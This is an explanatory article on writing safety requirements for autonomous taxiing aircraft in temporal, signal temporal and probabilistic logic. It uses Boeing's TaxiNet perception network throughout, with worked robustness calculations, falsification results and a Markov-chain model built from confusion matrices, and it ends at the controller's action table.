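# Writing safety requirements for autonomous vehicles and aircraft in temporal and probabilistic logic

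## What has to be decided before "stay on the taxiway" can be checked

Engineers state most safety requirements for automated cars and aircraft in ordinary language, such as "keep to the lane", "stop short of the obstacle" or "stay on the taxiway". Formal specification means restating such a requirement in a logic exact enough for a computer to check. The result, called a specification, is a statement that a run of the system, or a mathematical model of it, either satisfies or violates. For moving vehicles, engineers mostly use temporal logics, which add operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false logic. Signal temporal logic extends these to measured quantities such as distances, and probabilistic computation tree logic extends them to probabilities.

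Taxiing, the slow movement of an aircraft on the ground between gate and runway, is a convenient example because the task is easy to state. It also matters in practice, since ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities according to Boeing (2025). That year Boeing tested an automatic taxi system on a single-engine Cessna at a NASA facility in California, with the pilots largely hands-off. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reported the end of a three-year Airbus trial with 500 hours on the tarmac. Yet *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomous taxiing as unsolved.

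### What the plain words leave open

To mark a recording of an aircraft's path pass or fail against "stay on the taxiway", an engineer must first decide which part of the aircraft has to stay on. For cars, the natural answer is the whole vehicle. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) counts a lane-keeping run as a success if no part of the vehicle leaves its lane. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car is 2.164 m wide with its mirrors, so if the car is parallel to the lane, its centre may stray (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to either side. At an angle, the car needs more room. The same rule would fail almost every airliner, since wings routinely overhang the pavement. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) instead tracks a single point and counts a failure when it passes the runway edge, 10 m from the centreline, by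 which time the outer wheel is already over the edge.

The requirement also needs a duration. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) worked with Boeing on *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* and used the company's requirement that the aircraft keep within 1.5 m of the centreline. Their simulated runs lasted 30 seconds, so they did not test the later parts of longer taxis. They also wanted to start some runs up to 8 m from the centreline, but starting more than 1.5 m away would violate the requirement immediately. They therefore weakened it for those runs, giving the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and requiring it to stay there afterwards.

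Someone also has to decide how much failure is tolerable. In more than 4,000 simulated runs, Fremont and colleagues found that the system met the weaker requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway altogether in 9.1%. Those results are clearly unacceptable, but after retraining, one version left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, and the phrase "stay on the taxiway" gives no way to judge that figure. Read literally, it allows no failures at all, so a single bad run is enough to show that the system violates the requirement, and no number of good runs can prove that the system meets it.

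### State, signal and run

In a diagram of a straight taxiway seen from above, the painted centreline runs up the page. The cross-track error, p, is the sideways distance from the centreline to a chosen point on the aircraft, positive to the right of the line and negative to the left. The heading error, θ, is the angle between the centreline and the aircraft's tail-to-nose direction, positive when the aircraft points to the right.

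Both are state variables, which are quantities that the model tracks and the specification may refer to. The values of the state variables at one moment make up the state. A run is one continuous operation of the system, and a signal is the record of a state variable's values over a run. A temporal-logic specification is evaluated on signals.

The two variables are linked. In the model that Katz and colleagues use, each small step of time Δt changes the cross-track error by

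p ← p + vΔt sin θ,

where v is the taxi speed and the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one. At 5 m/s, the speed in their study, an aircraft pointing 3° to the right of the line slides about 0.26 m to the right every second. Steering acts one stage earlier. It changes the heading by θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ, where φ is the steering angle and L the distance between front and back wheels, here 5 m. An aircraft can therefore sit exactly on the centreline and already be on its way off it, which is why the state needs the heading as well as the position.

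A camera outputs pixels, not position or heading. One could in principle write the requirement in terms of pixels, but Katz and colleagues point out that specifying the admissible inputs would then mean defining every image that looks like a runway, whereas a range of positions and headings is easy to specify.

### TaxiNet and the closed loop

In the experimental Boeing system used as the running example here, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates p and θ from the pixels. Engineers train such a network on images for which they know the aircraft's true position. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies a version that takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and has 24 layers. Five are convolutional layers, which respond to local visual patterns, and three are dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, which combine those responses.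 The network outputs estimates of the cross-track error in metres and the heading error in degrees. On 11,108 images from Boeing, these estimates were off by an average of 1.185 m and 7.86°.

Both of TaxiNet's outputs are relative to the centreline, so, as Prince and colleagues point out, it cannot determine where on the airport the aircraft is. Its estimates can support a rule about distance from the centreline, but a rule about stopping before an active runway would need another state variable. Boeing is developing the system for taxiways, which curve and branch, but Fremont and colleagues tested it on a straight, simulated runway.

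A controller uses the two estimates to set a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, because each step affects the next. The loop makes it hard to predict the effect of a wrong estimate from the size of the error alone. The controller in Katz and colleagues' study follows the rule φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, using the estimates in place of the true values, with distances in metres and angles in degrees. Suppose each cycle takes one second and the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight along it. If the network places the aircraft 3 m too far to the left for one second, the controller steers 2.2° to the right, and the aircraft drifts about 0.36 m off the line before it returns. If the network makes the same error in every image, the aircraft moves right until its estimated position is on the line,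 and settles 3 m away from the line. If the error alternates between 3 m left and 3 m right, its average size is still 3 m, but the aircraft stays within about a quarter of a metre of the line.

Whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway depends on the controller as well as the network. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares several settings of a taxi controller. When the controller responds strongly to cross-track error, it over-corrects if the position estimate is wrong and takes the aircraft off the runway. A strong response to heading error lets the aircraft drift off course while the estimated heading looks correct.

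### A requirement on the system or on the network

"Stay on the taxiway" is a requirement on the whole control loop because it bounds the aircraft's true position, whatever the perception network outputs. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) similarly requires an aircraft to stay on the runway, using a wing camera, a perception network and a controller that steers in proportion to the network's estimates.

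A requirement can instead apply to the network alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report of a contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks, includes a taxi benchmark with such a requirement. The benchmark joins an image-based taxi controller to a second network that generates its runway images, and the combined network's output must stay within a margin of a simpler, linear model's output. Proving this does not show where the aircraft will end up, because the proof leaves out the aircraft's motion.

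Engineers need both kinds, and the hard part is getting from one to the other. Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true cross-track and heading errors instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the weaker requirement, so the wrong estimates had caused the failures. This test does not determine how accurate the network would have to be.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for the network's estimates from the system requirement. The paper models the controller and the aircraft's motion in coarse steps, confirms that the model is safe when every estimate is right, and then lets the estimates be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm finds the estimates that lead to an error state, which leaves the harmless ones by elimination. For example, an aircraft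 between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and pointing more than 11.66° further right has to turn left. The rule accepts any estimate that makes the controller turn left, including one that places the aircraft near the centre but still pointing well to the right. Ordinary accuracy testing would count that estimate as a mistake. The rule holds only for this controller.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) turns the same approach into a general method. It derives a specification for the network from the system's safety property, then proves the two parts separately. The paper identifies only one earlier attempt to verify such systems in this way.

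Keeping the two kinds apart also matters in practice. The specification refers to the true state, which a simulator can supply, but an aircraft in operation may have only the estimates. A monitor that compares TaxiNet's output with a 1.5 m limit will raise no alarm in the case above, where the aircraft is 3 m from the line and the estimate is zero.

### Always, eventually, until

Philosophers, most notably Arthur Prior, developed logics of tense in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using linear temporal logic to verify computer programs.

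In this logic, a run is a sequence of moments, and each basic statement is either true or false at each moment. In an invented run of five steps, one second apart, the aircraft moves at 5 m/s. It starts to the right of the line, turns towards it and then swings out again.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-track error p (m) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Heading error θ (degrees) | −6 | −7 | −4 | +8 | +1 |

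"Always", written G or □, requires a statement to be true at every step. On this run, "always within 3 m" holds, but "always within 1.5 m" fails because the distance exceeds 1.5 m at steps 0, 1 and 4.

"Eventually", written F or ◇, requires the statement to be true in at least one step. "Eventually within 1.5 m" holds because the aircraft is within 1.5 m at step 2. The operators can be nested. "Eventually always within 1.5 m" means that from some step onwards the aircraft stays within 1.5 m, and it fails here because the aircraft is at 1.6 m in the last step.

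"Until", written U, joins two statements. "Pointing left until within 1.5 m" holds because the heading error is negative at steps 0 and 1, and the aircraft is close enough at step 2. The heading after that doesn't matter. The second statement must come true at some point, so the formula would have failed if the aircraft had pointed left for the whole run without ever coming within 1.5 m. "Until" is the more basic operator, since "eventually A" is the same as "true until A", and "always A" is the same as "not eventually not A".

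Pnueli's logic applies to infinite sequences, but test recordings are finite, so they can refute some properties and not others. "Always within 1.5 m" is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and a single bad step refutes it for good. "Eventually within 1.5 m" is a liveness property, meaning that something good happens at some point. No finite recording can refute it, because the aircraft might still reach the line later. Katz and colleagues required their controller to keep the aircraft on the runway, which is a safety property, and to guide it towards the centre, which is a liveness property. Fremont and colleagues allowed ten seconds for the second type of requirement, so a test can show that it was violated.

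### The choices that every specification forces

Whoever writes out "stay on the taxiway" in full has to fix five things.

- The state variable. This may be the cross-track error, the heading error or both, and for the cross-track error it includes the point on the vehicle from which one measures.
- The distance threshold, the value beyond which the requirement counts as violated. For the same Boeing system Fremont and colleagues worked with 1.5 m, while Păsăreanu and colleagues, in the closed-loop study, worked with 8 m and added a limit of 35° on the heading error.
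- The time interval: when the requirement begins to apply, when it ends, and how long the aircraft may take to come back within the threshold if it starts outside.
- The probability bound, the largest probability of violation that the specification allows, together with its exposure, the unit over which one counts. One violation in a thousand means something quite different per time step, per taxi run and per hour.
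- The environment in which all this is supposed to hold. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted TaxiNet's test images by brightness and found that the network put the heading error in the right class for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. In their model of the closed loop, over two successive stretches of 20 time steps and from the same near-ideal starting conditions, the worst-case probability of straying too far was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark.

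The requirement might then be that, in daylight on dry, straight taxiways, the midpoint between the main wheels has a probability of at least 0.999 per taxi run of staying within 1.5 m of the centreline from the moment the automatic system takes over until the pilot takes back control. These figures are only illustrative.

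## Bounding a signal over time

A rule such as "stay within 1.5 m of the centreline from the moment the automatic system takes over" limits a measured distance over a period of time. Linear temporal logic formulas cannot express metres or seconds. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic proposed signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 to include both. Its basic statements are inequalities between measured quantities, and each temporal operator can include a time interval.

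### Syntax and meaning

The simplest STL formula is a predicate, f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state at one moment and f is any function that maps it to a number. For an aircraft that must stay within 1.5 m of the line, f(x) is 1.5 − |p|, where |p| is the absolute cross-track error. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") and φ U[a,b] ψ ("φ until ψ, with ψ coming true between a and b seconds from now"). "Eventually" (F[a,b] φ) and "always" (G[a,b] φ) are defined from "until" as before and also take an interval. An operator without an interval applies up to the end of the run.

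A formula is true or false at a given moment t of a given signal:

- f(x) ≥ 0 is true at t if the inequality holds for the state at t.
- ¬φ is true at t if φ is false at t, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both parts are.
- G[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at one or more of those moments.
- φ U[a,b] ψ is true at t if ψ is true at some moment t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ is true from t until t′.

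A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time zero. Published definitions differ in small ways. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows φ to be false already at t′, whereas *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) requires φ to be true at t′ as well.

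A convention is also needed for intervals that extend past the end of the recording. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) evaluates only the part of each interval that lies inside the recording. Under that rule, a 12-second recording in which the aircraft stays within 1.5 m throughout satisfies "always within 1.5 m for 30 seconds". A 6-second recording in which the aircraft has not yet come within 1.5 m violates "within 1.5 m at some point in the next ten seconds", even though the aircraft had four seconds left.

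Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans described in 1990, already attached time intervals to the operators. According to Lin and colleagues, STL differs from it only in requiring the basic statements to be predicates on the signal. In MTL, "within the limit" can be a label that is true or false at each moment and is defined elsewhere. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026) note in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* that STL grew out of metric interval temporal logic, a restricted form of MTL. Many engineers use the names MTL and STL almost interchangeably, and the TaxiNet formulas below, which their inventors call MTL, are also valid STL.

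### Robustness

A true-or-false result treats an aircraft that strays 1.51 m from the line like one that strays 30 m. In 2006 Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas defined a number, the robustness of a temporal-logic formula, that tells the two apart. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler gave STL its version in 2010, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). Robustness, written ρ, follows the structure of the formula:

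- For a predicate f(x) ≥ 0, ρ at time t is the value of f at t. For |p| ≤ 1.5 this is 1.5 − |p|, the margin in metres.
- For ¬φ, ρ is the robustness of φ with its sign reversed.
- For φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the smaller of the two values.
- For G[a,b] φ, ρ is the minimum of φ's robustness over the interval.
- For F[a,b] φ, ρ is the maximum over the interval.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, one takes each possible moment t′ in turn, finds the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's lowest robustness up to t′, and keeps the largest result.

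A run satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. Zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) points out. For example, an aircraft whose greatest distance from the line is exactly 1.5 m has a robustness of zero for both "at most 1.5 m" and "less than 1.5 m", but satisfies only the first.

Chen and colleagues prove, for a logic that includes STL, that the result stays the same as long as every predicate's margin changes by less than |ρ| at every moment. If a recording has a robustness of 0.6 m and the position measurements are accurate to within 0.2 m, measurement error cannot have turned a violation into a pass.

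### The two TaxiNet formulas

Boeing's requirement, in the form that Fremont and colleagues gave it, is

G(|p| ≤ 1.5).

The weaker version, for runs that start further from the line, is

F≤10 G(|p| ≤ 1.5),

where F≤10 means "at some moment in the next ten seconds". The paper prints the inequality without the bars around the cross-track error. With an error that is negative on the left, that would permit any distance to the left, so the bars have to be understood.

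The following invented run starts 6 m to the right of the line. The margin is 1.5 m minus the distance from the line, and the last row gives the smallest margin from each moment to the end of the run.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-track error p (m) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Margin (m) | −4.5 | −2.6 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
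| Smallest margin from here on (m) | −4.5 | −2.6 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The robustness of the first formula is the smallest margin, −4.5 m at the start, so the run violates that formula. The last row gives the robustness of "always within 1.5 m" from each moment on, and its maximum over the first ten seconds is the robustness of the second formula. That maximum is 0.6 m, so the run satisfies the second formula. This is the margin at 12 seconds, when the aircraft has overshot to 0.9 m on the left.

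The last row can never fall from left to right, because each later start leaves fewer moments in the minimum. Its largest value in the first ten seconds is therefore always the value at ten seconds, and on any run longer than that the second formula is equivalent to "always within 1.5 m from the tenth second on". What the aircraft does before then has no effect. It could roll onto the grass at four seconds, return by ten, and satisfy the formula. If the runway edge is 10 m from the line, as in Katz and colleagues' model, a second clause closes the gap:

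G(|p| ≤ 10) ∧ F≤10 G(|p| ≤ 1.5).

On the run above, the new clause has a robustness of 10 − 6 = 4 m. The smaller of 4 and 0.6 is 0.6, so the total stays the same.

A monitor can also work during a run. Chen and colleagues build on a method by Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and others that calculates the range of possible final robustness values, given the signal so far. At 12 seconds in the example, the second formula's final robustness can no longer exceed 0.6 m, but it can still fall far below zero.

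### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Fremont and colleagues used these formulas in 2020 in one of the first full studies of TaxiNet. Their toolkit, VerifAI, chooses test conditions, runs a simulation for each and records the robustness. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera images and calculated the aircraft's motion. Six parameters varied between runs: the aircraft's starting position along the runway, its starting position across it, its starting heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The second formula applied to the last 20 seconds of each 30-second run.

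The researchers drew the conditions at random. The aircraft started up to 8 m to either side of the line and up to 30° off its direction, at any time between 6 am and 6 pm, and two-thirds of the runs were dry. Almost half of the runs violated the second formula, but this is not a failure rate for ordinary taxiing, because an aircraft would rarely start 8 m off the line at a steep angle. Boeing supplied the network without revealing which images it was trained on, so that the team at the University of California, Berkeley, would not know where to look for gaps. The Berkeley team later trained its own copy with Boeing's settings and repeated the experiments, and the published figures come from the repeat.

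Plotting robustness against each parameter revealed the causes of the failures. The system consistently failed to track the line in the early morning, when the light was dim. When the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, robustness dropped to around −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 m from the line. Another runway crosses there and interrupts the painted markings. A pass rate would have identified the same stretch of runway but not shown that the aircraft was leaving the pavement.

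The third cause, the aircraft's own shadow, was harder to find. On cloudless days the system did very well at noon but badly in the afternoon, even though the light was still bright. The researchers noticed that the shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They ran a new series without clouds, varying only the time of day. When they repeated it with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

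Wrong estimates had caused all the failures, so the team retrained the network and left the controller unchanged. The new training sets were the same size as the old one.

| Training images | Satisfied the second formula | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws from the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
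| More images from the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The two versions trained on the general test conditions are almost equal by the formula, but one left the runway more than six times as often as the other, a difference that measuring only the 1.5 m requirement would have missed. The version trained with extra intersection images did better at the intersection, though it still typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding images to an existing training set worked less well. In one such experiment, a further 20% of intersection images lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%, while the same number of general images raised it to 85%. Fremont and colleagues called the remaining 14% failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a prototype Boeing did not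 intend to deploy.

### How long a violation lasts

The robustness of "always" is the margin at the worst moment, so it does not depend on how long a violation lasts. Suppose two invented runs each have ten steps at one-second intervals. At each step, the aircraft is either 1 m from the line, with a margin of 0.5 m, or 2 m from it, with a margin of −0.5 m. It is 2 m away for one step in run A and for the last seven steps in run B, yet both runs have a robustness of −0.5 m. This does not affect a pass-or-fail test, since both runs violate the formula, but a program that chooses between runs by robustness would rank them equally even though the violation lasts longer in run B.

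Halder, Kiltz and colleagues encountered the problem when planning paths for cars in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). In their example, a car has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. A path that returns to the lane afterwards has the same robustness for "always in lane" as one that does not, because both stray equally far at their widest point. They also drew 21 possible paths by hand for a car already out of its lane. The eleven that turned back towards the lane all had the same robustness, so a planner could not use it to pick the quickest return.

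Averaging the margin over time puts the runs in the right order, with 0.4 for run A and −0.2 for run B. But run A's score is positive even though the run violates the formula, because the nine good seconds outweigh the bad one. For this reason, *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) keeps separate totals for the parts of a signal that satisfy the formula and the parts that violate it. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015), which adds averaged temporal operators to the logic, also uses separate positive and negative values.

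Counting positive margins as zero before averaging gives run A −0.05 and run B −0.35. The signs are now right, but the average doesn't show how far a run exceeded the limit. A run with a single second at 5 m from the line, 3.5 m over the limit, would also get −0.35.

Averages cause more trouble when a formula has several clauses. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) describes one variant, AGM robustness, which replaces minimum and maximum with arithmetic and geometric means. Because "and" is normally computed as a minimum too, measures of this kind average over clauses as well as over time. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one clause has a robustness of −100 and another just holds, at 0.1. A measure based on a power mean, a generalised average, combines these into about −50, which halves the reported violation and hides which clause failed.

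Their own measure keeps the minimum and maximum and changes only the value of the predicate. It adds a term, w × τ/K, to the distance over the limit to account for the time that the violation has left to run. Here τ is the number of further steps, K is the number of the last step in the run and w is a weight. In the example, with K = 9 and w = 1.5, run A stays at −0.5, while run B gets −(0.5 + 1.5 × 6/9) = −1.5. In a simulated junction where the car had to make way for an ambulance, a planner using a purely time-based measure steered the car off the road and did not bring it back. With the combined measure, the car moved aside and soon returned to its lane. Evaluating the measure for one path took about twice as long as evaluating ordinary robustness, but this hardly affected the total planning time.

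The drawback is the weight, which sets how many metres one second counts as. The result is then no longer a distance, so the guarantee about measurement errors in metres no longer holds. The measure also counts only the worst single stretch of violation, so an aircraft that crosses the limit ten times scores the same as one that makes only the worst of those crossings.

Chen and colleagues instead add an operator to the logic for the total time during which a formula holds, so that one can require the aircraft to be within 1.5 m for at least eight of the ten seconds. Run A satisfies this with nine seconds, and run B violates it with three. The robustness is the eighth-largest margin, which is 0.5 m for run A and −0.5 m for run B. STL can also express such totals on sampled signals, although the paper says it cannot, by listing every combination of eight seconds out of ten. There are already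 45 of these, and the list becomes impractical for longer intervals.

The new operator makes the requirement more lenient, because the aircraft may now spend two seconds at any distance. A requirement can limit this by allowing less time for larger deviations, as does an electricity grid standard that Chen and colleagues use as an example. The standard forbids any voltage above twice the nominal peak, permits more than 1.7 times the peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, and allows longer totals for smaller excesses. A taxi requirement could similarly allow a short time beyond 1.5 m, a shorter time beyond 3 m and none beyond the pavement edge.

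How much duration matters depends on the runs compared. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested formal driving rules against people's preferences between pairs of recorded or simulated paths in 92 scenarios. Changing the score for distance to other vehicles from the worst violation to the sum of all violations reversed only six preferences, and agreement with people stayed at about 81%. Changing the rule about driving on the correct side to check the car's centre instead of its whole outline reversed 69.

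### Metres, degrees and seconds

In their closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues limited the aircraft's distance from the line, p, to 8 m and its heading relative to the line, θ, to 35°. In STL this is G(|p| ≤ 8 ∧ |θ| ≤ 35). An aircraft 7 m from the line and pointing 33° away from it has margins of 1 m and 2°. The robustness is the smaller number, 1, so the position determines it. If the engineer measures angles in radians, 2° becomes 0.035, and the heading determines the robustness instead. Changing the unit cannot turn a pass into a failure, but it changes how close the run seems to failing and which clause a search program will target. A clause about the time left before a collision would add a third unit, seconds.

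Grover and colleagues give a similar example with a robot that has to stay 2,000 mm from a wall in a room of at least 18 degrees. A robustness of −20 can mean that the room is freezing or that the robot is 2 cm too close to the wall.

Defining the function f involves more than choosing a unit. The predicates |p| ≤ 1.5 and p² ≤ 2.25 are true at the same moments, but at 6 m from the line the first has a robustness of −4.5 and the second −33.75. Chang and colleagues found that a natural choice of f, the area of the car outside the road, stops measuring how far the car has gone once the whole car is off the road, because the area then stays constant. They added the squared distance from the road to the score.

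The simplest remedy is to divide each margin by a typical size, such as the limit, which gives 1/8 = 0.125 for the position and 2/35 = 0.057 for the heading, whatever the units. But this assumes that using up nine-tenths of the permitted distance is as serious as using up nine-tenths of the permitted angle, and someone who knows the aircraft has to decide whether that is true. Weighted versions of STL, which multiply each clause by a chosen factor, have the same difficulty. Halder and colleagues object that good weights vary greatly between situations and are easy to misread.

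Other researchers bring the clauses to a common scale by predicting what happens next. Two aircraft 1 m to the right of the line have the same margin of 0.5 m, even if one is pointing 10° back towards the line and the other 10° away from it. At 5 m/s, the second will cross the limit in about 0.6 seconds if it doesn't steer. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, simulate many possible continuations and calculate the average probability over a short period that the predicate keeps its present truth value. They scale the result from −1 to 1, with negative values for predicates that are false now. For cars on a motorway, they sampled 1,000 continuations of 1.5 seconds each. This is too slow for use while driving, so they trained a statistical model to predict the result in less than 5 milliseconds per predicate. The later work on trajectory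 repair uses these values to decide which part of a rule-breaking plan to change first.

This removes the units and accounts for heading and speed, but the number depends on a model of the vehicle, a data set for the scaling and the choice of continuations. Lin, Li and Althoff draw the end points of the continuations evenly from a fixed range, so the resulting probability describes what the vehicle could do and may differ greatly from the probability that its controller will break the rule.

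Halder and colleagues avoid a common scale by ranking the requirements. They compare two paths on the most important requirement and move to the next only if the paths tie, so metres never have to be weighed against degrees. But exact values almost never tie, and a difference of a thousandth in the first requirement would outweigh a large difference in the second. They therefore sort each violation into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h can count as the same. The widths of the bands again depend on the units, and Halder and colleagues leave adjusting them automatically to future work.

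*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* reports that minimum and maximum are still the most common choice in testing and monitoring. They work well for Boeing's requirement because it has a single clause in metres, so there are no units to reconcile. A tester who also wants to know how long the aircraft was outside the limit can record that as a second number.

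## The probability of leaving the taxiway

An STL formula is true or false of one run, whereas a requirement such as "a probability of at least 0.999 per taxi run" concerns all the runs a system might produce. Testers can estimate that probability by simulating thousands of runs and counting the failures. They can also calculate it from a Markov chain, which models the system as a set of states with known probabilities of moving between them. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a language for stating requirements on Markov chains.

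### Markov chains

A discrete-time Markov chain moves between states in steps, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* defines a chain by five things: a set of states, the probability of each transition, the probability of starting in each state, a list of basic statements such as "off the taxiway", and a labelling of each state with the statements that hold in it. For each state, the probabilities of all transitions from it, including the transition back to itself, add up to one.

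Watson and colleagues give a small example with two ordinary states, here called A and B, and an error state.

| From | To A | To B | To error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row makes the error state absorbing, so the chain never leaves it. The probability of being in the error state after ten steps therefore equals the probability of reaching it at any point in those steps. This convention is sensible for an aircraft that has left the taxiway, because driving back onto the pavement does not undo the violation.

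### Probabilistic computation tree logic

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published PCTL in 1994. It has two kinds of formula. Path formulas describe a single run and use the familiar temporal operators, along with X ("in the next step"). "Until" and "eventually" can carry a limit on the number of steps, so F≤3 error means that an error occurs within three steps. State formulas are true or false of a state. They include the basic statements, their combinations with "not" and "and", and formulas of the form

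P≤q [path formula],

which is true of a state if the runs that start there satisfy the path formula with a probability of at most q. The symbol can also be ≥, < or >. Since a run either reaches an error or avoids it for ever, P≤0.01 [F error] is equivalent to P≥0.99 [G ¬error].

Because P≤q [...] is a state formula, it can appear inside another one. For example, P≤0.01 [F P≥0.5 [F≤3 error]] requires at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a state from which the chance of an error within three steps is at least 50%. STL has no counterpart to this formula, because STL formulas are evaluated on a single recorded signal, which doesn't show what else might have happened from the same state.

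When q is a specific number, P≤q [F error] is a requirement that is either satisfied or violated. Model checkers, the programs that evaluate such formulas, also accept the query P=? [F error], which sets no acceptable limit and returns the probability itself. In the example chain, P=? [F≤2 error] evaluates to 0.34 from state A, so A satisfies P≤0.4 [F≤2 error] and violates P≤0.3 [F≤2 error].

### How a model checker finds the number

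The calculation works backwards from the error. With no steps left, the probability of reaching the error is 1 in the error state and 0 everywhere else. With one step left, it is 0.2 from A and 0.1 from B, straight from the table. With two steps left, the program averages these values over the possible next states:

- From A: 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.
- From B: 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21.

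Another round gives 0.446 from A and 0.315 from B. Each round multiplies the list of probabilities by the table of transitions, so a horizon of k steps takes k multiplications. One can also work forwards by giving one starting state probability 1 and tracking how that probability spreads, which gives the same answer for that state.

The probability of "eventually" reaching the error, with no step limit, is the value that these rounds approach. A model checker can repeat the multiplication until the numbers stop changing, or solve linear equations. If a and b are the probabilities of eventually reaching the error from A and from B, then a = 0.2 + 0.6a + 0.2b and b = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.7b. The only solution is a = b = 1.

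### TaxiNet as a Markov chain

The aircraft's motion and its controller's rules are easy to write as a chain, but a camera and a 24-layer neural network are not. In their closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each possible estimate for each true state of the aircraft. The size of the table does not depend on how large the network is or how the camera works.

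The probabilities come from the 11,108 Boeing images, for which the true state is known. In 7,035 of them, the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead. For these images, the network estimated "straight" 4,748 times, "left" 2,139 times and "right" 148 times. Dividing these counts by 7,035 gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. A table of such counts is called a confusion matrix, and developers of neural networks usually produce one anyway.

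The model has five positions (far left, near left, centre, near right and far right) and three headings (left, straight and right). The boundaries between positions are 1.6 and 4.8 m from the line. The controller does not distinguish near from far, so the tables below combine the near and far estimates.

| True position | Estimate: left | Estimate: centre | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0 |
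| Near left | 0.372 | 0.627 | 0.001 |
| Centre | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 |
| Near right | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.660 |
| Far right | 0 | 0.240 | 0.760 |

| True heading | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Straight | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Right | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

The controller chooses one of three actions from the two estimates:

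| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

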